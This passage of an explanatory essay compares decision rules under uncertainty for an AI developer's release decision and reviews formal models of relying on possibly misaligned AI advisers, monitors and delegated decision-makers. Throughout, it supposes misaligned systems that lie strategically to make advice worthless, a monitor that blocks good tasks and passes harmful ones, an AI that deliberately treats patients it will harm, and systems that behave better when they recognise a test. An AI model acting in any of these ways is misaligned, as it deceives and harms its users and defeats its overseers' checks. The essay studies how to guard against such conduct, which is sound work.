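His main reply only helps a developer that has no idea of the probabilities, and many developers have a rough idea. If a developer is sure that the rate is either 5% or about 1%, and that the chance of 5% is less than one in four, it knows that full release has a positive expected payoff. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule can use this limit on the probability, but Wald's rule ignores it. Svensson's objection is therefore a good reason not to rely on a range of rates alone when there is evidence about which rates are more likely.

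### Unlikely models matter to a Bayesian too

An improbable model can also dominate a Bayesian's decision if the losses under it are large enough. *The Conquest of U.S. Inflation* (Cogley and Sargent, 2004) uses this to explain why the United States took so long to bring down inflation. By the early 1970s, the data weighed against the theory that a country could permanently lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation, but inflation stayed high until the early 1980s.

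Cogley and Sargent simulate a central bank with three models of inflation and unemployment. In the first, higher inflation lowers unemployment permanently, and in the second, only temporarily. In the third, only unexpected inflation affects unemployment, so the bank gains nothing from planned inflation and should aim for zero. The bank starts in 1960, giving 98% weight to the first model and 1% to each of the others. Every quarter until 2002, it receives the actual figures, re-estimates the models, updates their weights and chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss.

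By 1975, the third model had a weight of almost 1, but the simulated bank still kept inflation high. For most of the time before 1985, zero inflation would have made the economy unstable under at least one of the other two models. The expected loss under that model was infinite, which ruled out the policy as long as the model had any weight at all. The bank therefore chose to lower inflation slowly, and at the end of 1975 it planned to go from 7.75% to 6.25% over two years. It moved closer to zero inflation only when new estimates of the first two models stopped predicting that low inflation would cause a depression. Starting with a weight of 60% on the second model made almost no difference.

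As history, this explanation is incomplete. The simulated bank often chose inflation that was higher and more erratic than what actually happened, and Cogley and Sargent see some truth in rival explanations, such as the Federal Reserve's slowness to notice that productivity growth had fallen. The losses the bank feared also depended on how the first two models were estimated. When they were estimated to explain inflation from unemployment, lowering inflation by one point in the 1970s seemed to mean losing at least a fifth of a year's output. When Cogley and Sargent instead estimated them to explain unemployment from inflation, it seemed to mean losing almost none. Still, prominent economists of the time expected large losses. In 1978, Arthur Okun put them at about $200 billion of production per point, roughly a tenth of US output.

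A release decision can work the same way. Suppose the developer's estimate is 1%, but the developer also assigns a probability of 0.1% to a model in which full release would lose 1,000 per task. The expected payoff of full release falls from 0.5 to about −0.5, so a Bayesian refuses too. If that probability were 0.01%, the Bayesian would release, but a developer following the robust rule would refuse as long as the model was in the set.

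If the loss is infinite, even this difference disappears, and anyone who can describe a terrible enough outcome can block any decision. Cogley and Sargent mention a remedy called Occam's window, which drops every model whose probability is below a threshold. They compare the threshold to the limit on the imagined opponent in robust control. A Bayesian who uses Occam's window, like someone who uses robust control, has to decide which possibilities to ignore.

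### A plan that is sure to lose

Sims objects that worst-case reasoning is inconsistent because it can violate the sure-thing principle. According to this principle, someone who would prefer A to B after learning that an event had happened, and also after learning that it had not, should prefer A to B before finding out.

Take the two types of system with rates of 0.5% and 5.5%, and suppose the developer knows that the chance of the worse type is 20%. Full release has an expected payoff of

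0.75 − 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.25.

The developer plans to release the system and spends 0.1 per task on preparations. Meanwhile, an outside firm audits the system with a new method. The result is equally likely to be positive or negative, but nobody knows how it relates to the system's type. If the worse type always tests positive, a positive result raises the chance that the system is the worse type to 40%, and a negative result lowers it to 0. If the worse type always tests negative, the two figures swap.

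The developer then applies Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule after the audit. With either result, the chance of the worse type could be as high as 40%, which would make the expected payoff of release −0.25, so the developer cancels the release. It therefore loses 0.1 per task whatever the audit finds, and would have lost nothing if it had never prepared. A Bayesian who thought the audit equally likely to point either way would have kept the chance of the worse type at 20% and released the system.

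Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that people who avoid ambiguity have no good response to such situations. They can end up with a sure loss, like this developer, if they don't foresee the problem, and they may avoid information if they do. The developer would give up as much as 0.15 per task to keep the audit result sealed, since it would then go through with the release and gain 0.25 minus the 0.1 for preparations. It could also stick to its original plan after seeing the result, but then its decision would depend on what it once intended as well as on what it now knows.

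An earlier version, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), shows how strange this last solution can be. A ball is drawn from an urn that holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A person learns whether the ball is yellow and then bets $10 on black or red. Beforehand, the person can pay a fee to also receive $10 if the ball is yellow. If the fee is $3, someone who avoids ambiguity pays it and plans to bet on red, because red and yellow together have a known chance of two-thirds. If the fee is $4, the same person declines and plans to bet on black, which has a known chance of one-third. If the ball is not yellow, the choice between red and black is the same whether or not the person paid, but sticking to the plan means betting on red after paying and on black after declining. The plan therefore lets money already spent influence the decision, which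 economics teachers tell students to avoid.

### Whether inconsistency is irrational

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, agrees that it is irrational to walk into a sure loss. But he argues that anyone who takes ambiguity seriously must give up at least one of three things: allowing for every attitude to ambiguity, always wanting to carry out their earlier plans, and making each later decision without regard to the past. Which to give up is a matter of preference, and he knows of "no fundamental canon of rationality" that should make everyone uncomfortable with the same choice.

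Siniscalchi also gives a less strange explanation for why people avoid information. Information is valuable in itself even under ambiguity, but receiving it can stop people from carrying out a plan they prefer. If the developer could sign a binding contract to release the system, it would have no reason to avoid the audit. Nehring (2009), in *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity*, agrees with Al-Najjar and Weinstein that a dislike of ambiguity shouldn't be treated as rational, but thinks aiming for robustness is different. He thinks robust choices depend on context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

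Barlevy likewise considers the choice between the Bayesian and robust rules a matter of taste. He cites Yaari's 1998 finding that people who maximise expected utility can also be led to accept certain kinds of bets that guarantee a loss.

Taste is a weaker defence when other people bear the consequences. Sims thinks that someone buying a washing machine may take shortcuts that a central bank should not, and a developer releasing a system to millions of people is more like the central bank. But the developer can avoid the sure loss and keep the robust rule if, before the audit, it compares plans that cover both results and commits to one. Releasing after either result has an expected payoff of 0.25 before preparation costs, however the audit relates to the system's type, because the more one result raises the chance of the worse type, the more the other lowers it. Releasing only after a negative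 result could have an expected payoff as low as −0.125. A developer that commits to releasing after either result would have to do so even though the chance of the worse type, given the result it sees, might be 40%.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suspect that people avoid Ellsberg's unknown urn out of habit. Caution is sensible in ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet with hidden odds may have rigged them, but people carry it over to experiments where nobody can rig anything. This is a weaker objection to caution when a developer has grounds to suspect that its system behaves better when it recognises a test, because the evidence may then be slanted in the system's favour.

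### Guarding against the wrong errors

Sims's other charge implies that robust decisions are often not cautious enough. He argues that economists guard against small errors in a model's coefficients while taking for granted much larger things they do not know. In 2001, he gave the examples of whether steady inflation raises or lowers output in the long run, and whether very low inflation could turn into a deflation that the central bank could not stop. The studies of robust monetary policy he examined ignored the danger of such a deflation because their models let interest rates fall below zero without limit. At the end of 2008, the Federal Reserve cut its main rate almost to zero and kept it there for seven years.

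Part of the problem is mathematical. Economists usually write these models in terms of deviations from a normal state of the economy and assume they know the best policy for that state. This can leave out most of the effect of uncertainty. In Brainard's problem with ā = 1 and σ = 0.5, the best response to a shock is 0.8 times its size. Suppose the shock averages 2 but is 2.1 this time. Uncertainty about the effect of policy should lower the response from 2.1 to 1.68, a cut of 0.42. An economist who takes the normal response of 2 as given will adjust only the reaction to the extra 0.1, a cut of 0.02.

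Sims thinks professional habits also play a part. When a question is publicly disputed, economists hesitate to put probabilities on it and often assert their own side's view instead.

A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose it estimates from its tests that the rate is between 0.7% and 1.4%, and it guards against every rate in that range. Full release gains at least 0.3 per task across the range, so the developer calls its decision robust. But if the tests leave out a tenth of the system's future work, and the rate there is 20%, the overall rate could be about 3.3%, and full release would lose about 0.63 per task. The developer's range allowed for chance error in the test results, but the tasks missing from the tests were a larger danger.

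This is a criticism of how people use the robust rule more than of the rule itself. A Bayesian who never thinks about the missing tenth will also release the system, and Sims accepts that people doing a formal Bayesian analysis are likely to use conventional priors and overlook some sources of uncertainty. He worries that the word "robust" makes people less likely to look for what they have left out.

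Del Negro and Schorfheide (2004), in *Monetary Policy Analysis with Potentially Misspecified Models*, offer a Bayesian way to allow for errors of unknown form. They take a detailed model of the US economy and add parameters that measure how far the data depart from it. They put a prior on these parameters and update it with data from 1983 to 2004. To compare policies, they also need an assumption about whether the model's errors would change if the central bank changed its policy. The estimated gain from each policy varies with this assumption, but the general advice that the bank should not respond strongly to output growth or weakly to inflation is fairly stable.

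A developer could similarly release a system to a few customers and estimate how much its behaviour in use differs from its behaviour in tests. To apply that estimate to a wider release, the developer would have to make an assumption about whether the difference would stay the same with new customers and tasks.

### What full insurance costs

In *Insurance Policies for Monetary Policy in the Euro Area*, Kuester and Wieland (2008) measured how much a central bank would lose by preparing for the worst. When the euro was new, economists at the European Central Bank had four quite different models of the euro-area economy. An interest-rate rule designed for one model could work very badly in another, sometimes making the economy unstable.

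Kuester and Wieland calculated two compromise rules. One minimised the average loss, giving each model a probability of 25%, and the other minimised the loss in whichever model was worst. They measured losses by how much inflation, output and interest rates fluctuated. The worst-case rule reduced the loss in the worst model by 7% compared with the equal-weights rule. It raised the average loss by 17% if the bank cared nothing about output, and by 6% if it cared about output as much as inflation. Kuester and Wieland consider these increases moderate, but the reduction in the worst model's loss was also moderate.

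Kuester and Wieland then calculated that a Bayesian would have to put a probability of 96% to 100% on a single model to choose the worst-case rule. After they updated the equal weights with data from 1999 to 2005, that model's probability was about 10%, while another's had risen to 70%. The worst-case rule did not change with this evidence, because all four models stayed in the set. A bank that used detection-error probabilities could have dropped models that the data would have shown to be wrong. The rule was also easy to get wrong, because smoothing interest rates slightly more than it prescribed caused much larger losses in one of the other models.

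Under the worst-case rule, the bank's policy depended mostly on the model with the highest losses even under the best policy for it. The bank therefore designed its policy for an economy that would do fairly badly anyway, and accepted worse results in economies where it could have done more good.

Kuester and Wieland recommend a compromise that gives half the weight to the average loss and half to the worst loss. If the average weights all four models equally, a Bayesian who put 62.5% on the worst model and 12.5% on each of the others would choose the same policy. Those beliefs are still pessimistic, but the compromise responds to new evidence and is less sensitive to small mistakes in carrying it out. Its results still depend on the four models the bank started with.

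### Finding the beliefs behind a refusal

Sims recommends this kind of calculation as the proper use of worst-case reasoning. The analyst finds the robust decision, works out which probabilities would justify it, and asks whether anyone holds them. If the probabilities make no sense, the analyst should discard the decision. If they are close to what the decision-makers believe, even though simpler methods led to a very different policy, the decision-makers have learned something about their own beliefs.

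In the running example, a Bayesian would refuse to release the system if they put at least 40% on a rate of 5% and the rest on a rate of zero, since

0.4 × 5% = 2%.

The developer can now ask its staff whether they think the chance of a 5% rate is at least 40%. If nobody does, and everyone is confident the system would otherwise be harmless, refusal is hard to justify on Bayesian grounds.

However, any set of probabilities with a mean misbehavior rate of at least 2% would justify the same refusal. If the rate is otherwise 1%, a 25% chance of a 5% rate is enough. So is a 2.6% chance that the system misbehaves on 40% of tasks, although that rate lies outside the developer's original range. Staff who dismiss the first set of beliefs might find the last one reasonable. The developer should therefore look at several sets before concluding that nobody could hold beliefs that justify refusing.

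The method does not work for every decision. Barlevy points out that no set of probabilities for the road's direction would make the hiker's worst-case path the shortest on average. Hansen and Sargent would not accept the method as a test either, since they do not treat worst-case probabilities as beliefs. But a developer that dismisses a 40% chance as absurd can make at least some judgments about probability, and it should use them in its decision. If its staff cannot say whether 40% is too high, Barlevy's defence of the robust rule applies.

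### Rules between the extremes

Several other rules give weight to bad outcomes without basing the decision only on the worst one. Leonard Savage, who also gave the Bayesian rule its best-known axioms, considered the worst-case rule too pessimistic. In 1951, he proposed **minimax regret** instead. Regret is the difference between the payoff a decision brings and the best payoff possible in the same circumstances. The developer finds the largest regret each scope could cause and picks the scope whose largest regret is smallest.

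If the rate is zero, the best choice is full release, with a payoff of 1, so a developer that chose a scope of x regrets losing 1 − x. If the rate is 5%, the best choice is no release, and the developer regrets losing 1.5x. Regret is smaller at the rates in between. The largest regret is lowest when the two are equal:

1 − x = 1.5x, so x = 0.4.

If the developer releases the system for 40% of the possible tasks, its regret is at most 0.6 per task, compared with a maximum of 1 if it doesn't release the system at all and 1.5 if it releases it for every task.

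As long as the highest rate in the range is at least 2%, the best scope is 2% divided by that rate. The scope is 0.95 if the range ends at 2.1% and 0.2 if it ends at 10%, so the developer's decision changes gradually instead of jumping from full release to none. The rule also ignores harm that no decision could have prevented. Ignoring such harm would have helped in the euro area, where Kuester and Wieland's worst-case rule did as well as any rule could in the worst model, but in another model its extra losses were equivalent to raising the standard deviation of inflation by as much as 0.77 percentage points. The equal-weights rule added at most 0.32 points in any model.

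An odd weakness of minimax regret is that adding an option nobody would choose can change the decision. Suppose the developer could also release a version without safeguards, which would gain 3 per task if the rate is zero but lose 10 if it is 5%. The developer rejects this version because its regret could be 10. But since a payoff of 3 is now possible, fully releasing the ordinary version could cause a regret of 2, and any smaller scope could cause more. The developer therefore raises the ordinary version's scope from 0.4 to 1.

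The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed averaging the best and worst cases. Under the **Hurwicz rule**, a developer that gives the best case a weight of α values full release at

α × 1 + (1 − α) × (−1.5) = 2.5α − 1.5,

and goes ahead if α is above 0.6. With α = 0 this is Wald's rule. Ellsberg's rule uses the best estimate in place of the best case. The Hurwicz rule uses no information about rates between the extremes, and the developer still has to choose α. Because the payoff is a straight line, the answer is again all or nothing.

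**Smooth ambiguity aversion**, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji introduced in 2005, brings probabilities back. The developer works out the expected payoff under each model, passes it through a curve that gives extra weight to poor results, and then averages across the models using their probabilities. With an exponential curve, this means choosing the scope that maximises

−k ln Σ πᵢ exp(−V(x, pᵢ)/k),

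where a lower k means a stronger dislike of ambiguity. This is the same formula as the penalty form when the developer doubts only the weights on its models. With 90% on a rate of 1% and 10% on a rate of 5%, the best scope is about 0.55k, up to full release. The developer releases to 55% of the possible tasks if k is 1, and fully if k is 2.

| Rule | What the developer supplies | Scope |
|---|---|---|
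| Best estimate | A rate of 1% | 1 |
| Bayesian | 90% on a rate of 1%, 10% on 5% | 1 |
| Worst case | A range of 0 to 5% | 0 |
| Half Bayesian, half worst case | The same probabilities and range | 0 |
| Minimax regret | A range of 0 to 5% | 0.4 |
| Hurwicz | The same range and a weight on the best case | 1 if the weight is above 0.6, otherwise 0 |
| Smooth ambiguity | 90% on 1%, 10% on 5%, and k = 1 | 0.55 |

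Smooth ambiguity aversion partly answers Svensson's objection, since a model has less influence as it becomes less likely. If the probability of a 5% rate falls from 10% to 1%, a developer with k = 1 releases the system fully. It does not answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who apply their criticisms to this rule as well. Like the penalty form, it lets an improbable but enormous loss dominate the decision. Suppose a developer assigns a probability of 0.01% to a model in which full release would lose 1,000 per task, and the rest to a rate of 1%. A Bayesian would still release the system fully, expecting to gain 0.4 per task, but a developer with k = 1 would release it for fewer than two tasks in a thousand.

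## Formal models of relying on an AI of unknown alignment

The rules in the previous sections come mostly from economists who feared that their understanding of an economy was wrong. Unlike an economy, an AI system might try to mislead the people who rely on it. Since 2025, economists and philosophers have built models of this problem, in which a human has to decide how much to rely on a system without knowing whether it shares the human's aims.

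### How likely alignment has to be

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, consider a user with an AI adviser. With a known probability α, the adviser is aligned and truthfully reports what it believes. Otherwise it is misaligned and may send any message at all. The user picks the way of responding to advice that maximises

α × (average payoff with a truthful adviser) + (1 − α) × (lowest average payoff a misaligned adviser could cause).

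This has the form of the Hurwicz rule, except that the weight is a probability rather than a degree of optimism. The user assumes the worst case for a misaligned adviser because they cannot rule out any message it might send, whether or not they think it is hostile.

Suppose a statement is equally likely to be true or false, the adviser knows which, and the user earns 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one. If the user follows the advice, they earn 1 with an aligned adviser and, at worst, 0 with a misaligned one. Their guaranteed payoff is therefore

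α × 1 + (1 − α) × 0 = α.

Ignoring the advice earns one half on average, so the user should follow it only if α is above one half. Doing the opposite of what the adviser recommends is risky even if α is lower and the adviser is probably misaligned, because a misaligned adviser might also tell the truth, and then the user would always be wrong.

The threshold is one half because below it a misaligned adviser can lie often enough to make the advice uninformative. If α is 0.4 and a misaligned adviser lies five times out of six, the advice is correct with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6, which is exactly one half, so it contains no information. If α is above one half, the truthful reports of an aligned adviser are enough to make the advice correct more than half the time, however often a misaligned adviser lies.

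A misaligned adviser has a harder time making its advice worthless when there are more possible answers. Suppose a machine has one of ten equally likely faults, and the adviser knows which. A misaligned adviser would have to bring the share of correct reports down to 0.1, and it cannot do this if α is above 0.1. A user who follows the advice is guaranteed a payoff of α, compared with 0.1 from guessing. If α is 0.3, the user triples their chance of success by trusting an adviser that is probably misaligned. Dworczak and Smolin prove that with N possible states of the world, the threshold lies between 1/N and one half. If the adviser can hold K different beliefs and none of them is a weighted sum of the others, the threshold is 1/K.

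These low thresholds apply only when weak evidence is useful. If a correct repair has a payoff of 1, a wrong repair has a payoff of −1, and the user can leave the machine alone for a payoff of 0, then following the advice has a guaranteed payoff of α − (1 − α). This is positive only if α is above one half, even though there are still ten possible faults.

When the user has only two options and no information of their own, the threshold is never below one half, and it can be well above. Let G be the average gain from acting in the cases where acting is right, and L the average loss from acting in the cases where it is wrong, both counted over all cases. Dworczak and Smolin show that the user should trust all the advice if α is above

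max(G, L) / (G + L),

and none of it if α is lower.

The formula applies to a developer that adds a monitor, a second AI system that checks each task and blocks it if the released system is about to take a serious misaligned action. Suppose the monitor can always identify these tasks. With the payoffs of the running example and a rate of 1%, the good tasks gain 0.99 per available task and the bad ones lose 0.01 × 49 = 0.49. An aligned monitor would raise the payoff of full release from 0.5 to 0.99. A misaligned one could block every good task and let the bad ones through, making the payoff −0.49. The developer should therefore let the monitor decide only if the chance that it is aligned is above 0.99/1.48, or about 67%.

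The threshold falls to 50% at a rate of 2%, where G and L are equal, and rises back to about 67% at 4%. The monitor is easiest to justify when the developer would otherwise be undecided, because a misaligned monitor can then do the least damage to the decision.

### Cutting back extreme advice

A user who can follow advice partially has better options than following it completely or ignoring it. Dworczak and Smolin prove that the best rule always amounts to choosing a set of beliefs, which they call a trust region. The user adopts any belief the adviser reports from inside the region and replaces any belief outside it with the closest one on the region's boundary. Two beliefs are close if acting on one when the other is correct reduces the user's payoff only slightly.

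A misaligned adviser can send any message, so the harm it can do depends on which responses the user is ever willing to make, not on which message triggers which response. The user can limit this harm by ruling out extreme responses. They should then match messages to the remaining responses in whatever way works best with a truthful adviser, which means making the right response to each report if it is allowed and the nearest allowed response if it isn't.

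For a true-or-false question, the region is a range of probabilities around the user's prior. Suppose the prior is one half, an honest adviser is equally likely to believe any probability from 0 to 1, and the user's loss is the square of the error in their final estimate. If α is 0.9, Dworczak and Smolin's formula gives a trusted range of about 0.24 to 0.76. A user who hears that a statement is 99% likely to be true should act as if it were about 76% likely.

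The figure of 0.76 comes from asking who sends very confident reports. An aligned adviser sends one above 0.76 only when it believes it, and its beliefs in those cases average 0.88. A misaligned adviser does the most harm by reporting near-certainty that the statement is true when it believes the opposite, and its beliefs in those cases average 0.25. About 81% of the reports above 0.76 come from the aligned adviser, so the average belief behind them is

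0.81 × 0.88 + 0.19 × 0.25 ≈ 0.76.

The trusted range grows slowly with α. It is 0.45 to 0.55 when α is 0.6, and 0.08 to 0.92 when α is 0.99. Even a 1% chance of misalignment is therefore a reason not to act on near-certain advice alone. Dworczak and Smolin suggest that a hospital could apply this to a system that estimates the probability of cancer from scans. Doctors would use intermediate estimates as reported, but would want other evidence, such as a follow-up test, before treating a very high or very low estimate as conclusive.

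The rule also avoids a problem from the previous section, where a developer using worst-case reasoning wanted to abandon its plan as soon as it saw an audit result. Dworczak and Smolin show that, if the possible messages and the user's private information are finite, the misaligned adviser has a single strategy against which the best rule is optimal after every message. The user can therefore follow the rule without ever acting against their own judgment. They can also combine the adjusted advice with their own information by ordinary Bayesian updating.

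The user has to know α, though. If they know only that it lies between 0.4 and 0.9, and they apply worst-case reasoning to α as well, they have to act as if it were 0.4, which means ignoring the adviser altogether on a true-or-false question. The model takes this probability as given and does not address whether alignment tests could supply it.

### Limiting what a system can see and do

Users can discount advice only if they make the final decision. Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who hands the decision to an AI but sets limits beforehand. Treating a patient has a payoff of 1 if the treatment helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving a patient untreated has a payoff of 0. The designer knows what share of each group of patients the treatment would help, but only the AI can identify those patients. The designer fixes what share of each group the AI must treat and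 restricts the information it can use to choose whom to treat.

The designer scores each plan by

η × (worst case) + (1 − η) × (best case),

where η is the weight on the worst case. In the worst case, the AI works against the designer, and the information it receives also happens to be as useful as possible for doing harm. In the best case, the AI is aligned and the information is as useful as possible for doing good.

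In a group where the treatment helps 40% of patients and harms the rest, the designer would treat nobody without the AI, since treating everyone has a payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. If the designer gives the AI unrestricted information and a quota of 40%, an aligned AI treats exactly the patients who benefit, for a payoff of 0.4. A misaligned AI fills its quota with patients whom the treatment harms, for a payoff of −0.4. Treating nobody has a payoff of 0, so relying on the AI is worthwhile only if η is below one half.

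With a smaller quota, the possible gain is still only as large as the possible loss. If the quota is 20%, the designer could gain or lose 0.2. But having some quota does help. An early version of the model, in Fudenberg and Liang's *Friend or Foe* (2025), had none. The AI reported how patients' characteristics related to the treatment's success, and the designer treated every patient who was more likely than not to benefit. A misaligned AI could report that the treatment helps two-thirds of a subgroup containing 60% of the patients, and nobody else. The designer could not detect this lie because it agrees with the known average of 40%. The designer could then treat the whole subgroup even though the treatment harms everyone in it, for a payoff of −0.6.

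### Why the input limits are one-sided

To get better terms, the designer has to restrict what the AI can learn about the patients. Suppose it receives only information that leaves every patient with at least a 20% chance of benefiting. At best, this information could identify a quarter of the group as certain to benefit and leave everyone else at 20%, which matches the known average:

0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 20% = 40%.

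The designer sets the quota at 25%. An aligned AI treats the patients who are certain to benefit, for a payoff of 0.25. The worst a misaligned AI can do is treat patients with a 20% chance of benefiting, for a payoff of 0.25 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.15. The possible gain is now larger than the possible loss, and a designer who weights the two cases equally values the plan at 0.05 instead of 0. That designer would do only slightly better with the best quota, which is about 22.5%.

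Restricting the information on the other side makes both the best and worst payoffs worse than with no restriction. If the information could never show that a patient had more than an 80% chance of benefiting, the AI would have to treat half the group to do the most good. The best payoff would be 0.3 and the worst −0.5.

Evidence of benefit and evidence of harm are treated differently because the designer would otherwise treat nobody in this group, so the AI is useful only for finding patients who will benefit. The more clearly it can identify them, the fewer patients it needs to treat, which leaves less room for harm. Knowing which patients the treatment is sure to harm mainly helps a misaligned AI choose whom to harm. But hiding this information also makes an aligned AI miss some patients who would benefit, because they stay mixed in with the rest. In the example, it misses 15% of the group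 this way. If the treatment helps more than half of a group, the restriction is reversed. The designer would otherwise treat everyone, so the AI is useful for finding exceptions, and it should see clear evidence of harm but only limited evidence of benefit.

How tight the limit should be depends on η. For the group with a 40% success rate, Fudenberg and Liang's formulas imply that the designer should set no input limit if η is below 0.3. As η rises above 0.3, the limit gradually tightens, and at about 0.83 the designer stops relying on the AI.

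### Which decisions to hand over first

The designer should first rely on the AI in groups where the treatment helps close to half the patients. In Fudenberg and Liang's example, the treatment helps 44% of younger adults, 70% of the middle age group and 10% of the oldest patients. As the designer becomes more cautious, they withdraw the AI from the oldest patients when η reaches 0.56, from the middle group at 0.71 and from the younger adults at 0.9.

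These cutoffs depend on how much protection the input limits can provide. A minimum on patients' chances of success cannot exceed the group's average. In a group with a 40% success rate, even under the tightest limit, a misaligned AI can treat patients with nearly a 40% chance, at an average loss of 0.2 each. In a group with a 10% success rate, the loss is 0.8 each. An aligned AI gains 1 for each patient it treats in either group. Relying on the AI is therefore worthwhile up to a weight of 1/1.2, or 0.83, in the 40% group and 1/1.8, or 0.56, in the 10% group.

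This is the opposite of a common instinct to automate the decisions that look easy and leave the difficult ones to people. In a group where nearly everyone or nearly no one should receive the treatment, a simple rule already does well, so an AI can improve the results only a little but could make them much worse. Likewise, the monitor for the released system was easiest to justify near the break-even rate. The result assumes, however, that the AI knows who would benefit. If a decision is close because nobody can predict the outcome, an AI may not help there either.

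The input limits are hard to set in practice because the designer has to know how much each piece of information could reveal about the outcome without knowing how the two are related. Fudenberg and Liang treat the limits as the designer's free choice and suggest that later research work out which limits real data would allow. A hospital could perhaps restrict a narrow system to a few coarse variables, but a general-purpose system already has a great deal of information from training and can often look up more.

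### Trusting a system with everything or in one context

Herrmann and colleagues model a decision-maker who puts probabilities on an AI system's beliefs and values, rather than considering worst cases, and delegates to it if she expects to do better that way. They separate three things that affect whether she should delegate: how accurate the system's beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and its reach, meaning which decisions and options are open to it.

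Herrmann and colleagues first ask when a person should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an AI system. If she and the system have the same values, she must meet a condition that Dorst and colleagues established in 2021 and called total trust. Under this condition, whenever she learns that the system expects a quantity to be at least a certain size, she comes to expect that too. Herrmann and colleagues prove that if their values may differ, she should delegate every decision only if learning the system's beliefs and values would lead her to share its preference between any two options. In practice, this means she must expect near-perfect alignment.

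Trust in one context requires much less. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the decision-maker thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The system will estimate the chance at either 60% or 40%. She believes that rain is certain if the estimate is 60% and impossible if it is 40%. She can let the system decide whether to buy the ticket before she knows the price. If the price is below 40 cents, the system always buys, as she would. Between 40 and 60 cents, it buys only when its estimate is 60%, which is when she believes rain is certain. Above 60 cents, neither would buy. She therefore expects delegating to be at least as good as deciding alone at any price, even though her estimates of the chance of rain differ from the system's.

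A different ticket shows why she still can't trust the system with everything. Suppose the ticket costs 90 cents, with a full refund if the system puts the chance of rain at 40%. She should buy it, because she pays only when rain is certain and so expects to gain 5 cents. The system would decline it, since it never thinks rain is more than 60% likely. The proof of the general theorem is similar. If she would still disagree with the system about any pair of options after learning what it believes and wants, someone can construct a decision that matters only in that case, and delegating it would be a mistake.

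Suppose that in the running example the system takes a serious misaligned action on 0.5% of tasks in nine-tenths of its work, and on 11% in the rest. Full release has a payoff of

0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × (−4.5) = 0.225.

Releasing the system only for the safer work has a payoff of 0.675, three times as much. The developer can get this gain without improving the system's alignment, but it has to know where the system behaves worse and be able to keep the system out of that work.

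### Counting what a system can reach

A capable system may face different decisions from the person it replaces. It may find opportunities that she could not have used, or get into high-stakes situations that she would never have faced. Herrmann and colleagues therefore score the person on the decisions she would face and the system on the decisions it would face.

Each decision in the scoring method is a gamble that one can accept or reject. The *loss* is the average size of the mistakes, counting both losing gambles accepted and winning gambles rejected. The *gain* is the average winnings from gambles accepted. The net score is the loss minus the gain, so lower is better. The decision-maker delegates if the system's net score on its gambles is no higher than her net score on hers.

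In the paper's example, Alice and Bob have the same values and beliefs, but Alice can choose among only three boxes with uncertain contents, while Bob can also open two others that never lose money. The score is average loss minus average gain, so lower is better. Alice's average loss is 2.56 and her average gain is 2.67, for a score of −0.11. Bob's are 1.53 and 3.10, for a score of −1.57. Alice should therefore delegate to Bob, although he is no better at making decisions. She should delegate even if he charges a modest fee, which is a simple form of misalignment.

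The net score is flawed because it counts a rejected winning gamble twice, once as an added loss and once as a missing gain. Suppose Alice faces a box that wins 10 or loses 12 with equal probability, and leaves it closed. She earns nothing, and her score is 5 because of the missed winnings. A misaligned system opens a box that wins 4 or loses 6, also with equal probability. Its score is 3 − 2 = 1, which is lower, so under the rule Alice should delegate, although she would lose 1 on average by doing so. When both face the same gambles, Herrmann and colleagues compare only the losses, which gives the same answer as comparing expected payoffs. A developer comparing different sets of decisions should use expected payoffs. In the example of Alice and Bob, these are 0.67 and 1.9, so delegating is still better.

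### What each model takes as known

| | Dworczak and Smolin | Fudenberg and Liang | Herrmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the final choice | The user | The AI, within limits | The AI, if the human delegates |
| What the human must know | The probability of alignment and how well informed the adviser is | Each group's success rate and how much the inputs could reveal | Probabilities for the system's beliefs, its values and the decisions it will face |
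| Where worst-case reasoning comes in | What a misaligned adviser says | Whom a misaligned AI treats, and how the inputs relate to outcomes | Nowhere |
| Main protection | Cutting back extreme advice | Quotas and one-sided input limits | Delegating only in suitable contexts |

The user in Dworczak and Smolin's model guards against every form misalignment could take but still relies on an estimate of how likely misalignment is. If a developer believes that its monitor has an 80% chance of being aligned, letting the monitor decide guarantees a payoff of about 0.69, compared with 0.5 without the monitor. If the true chance is 60%, the guarantee falls to about 0.40, which is worse than having no monitor. An error in α is therefore harmful in the same way as an error in the misalignment rate under the best-estimate rule.

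Fudenberg and Liang's designer needs no such probability, because η may express how much the designer cares about the worst case. But then no evidence can show that the designer has chosen η well, a problem shared by the penalty parameter θ. If the designer instead sets η equal to the probability of misalignment, the criterion comes close to Dworczak and Smolin's but is more pessimistic, because it assumes that nature sides with a misaligned AI.

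Herrmann and colleagues can use evidence about how misaligned systems usually behave, which the other two models leave out. A system that is slightly too eager to please and one that sabotages its users' work are both misaligned, but they call for different decisions. Their approach has the Bayesian weakness discussed earlier, since it gives no protection against conduct the decision-maker has not thought of. For a developer that can estimate the chance of misalignment but not what a misaligned system would do, Dworczak and Smolin's approach seems the most natural of the three, because it averages over whether the system is misaligned and assumes the worst case only for how a misaligned system would behave.

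### From one decision to a general release

Applying this division to the release decision shows why 50% is not a general threshold for trust. Suppose an aligned system never takes a serious misaligned action, so that full release has a payoff of 1. If a misaligned system would take such an action on at most 5% of tasks, the threshold for α is 60%, as under the Hurwicz rule. If it might do so on 40% of tasks, the worst payoff is −19 and the threshold is 95%. If it might do so on every task, the threshold is 98%. Knowing that a system is "probably aligned" is therefore of little use to a developer that does not also know how badly a misaligned system could behave.

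A general release also means that many people rely on the same system. If a million users each follow an adviser with α = 0.7 on a true-or-false question, each has at least a 70% chance of being right. But their outcomes are not independent, so in the worst case there is a 30% chance that every user is wrong at once, which matters if harm compounds. Users who consulted systems with different flaws would be less likely to all be wrong together. Fudenberg and Liang cite work by Collina and colleagues in which competition among several differently misaligned systems gives results close to those of an aligned one.

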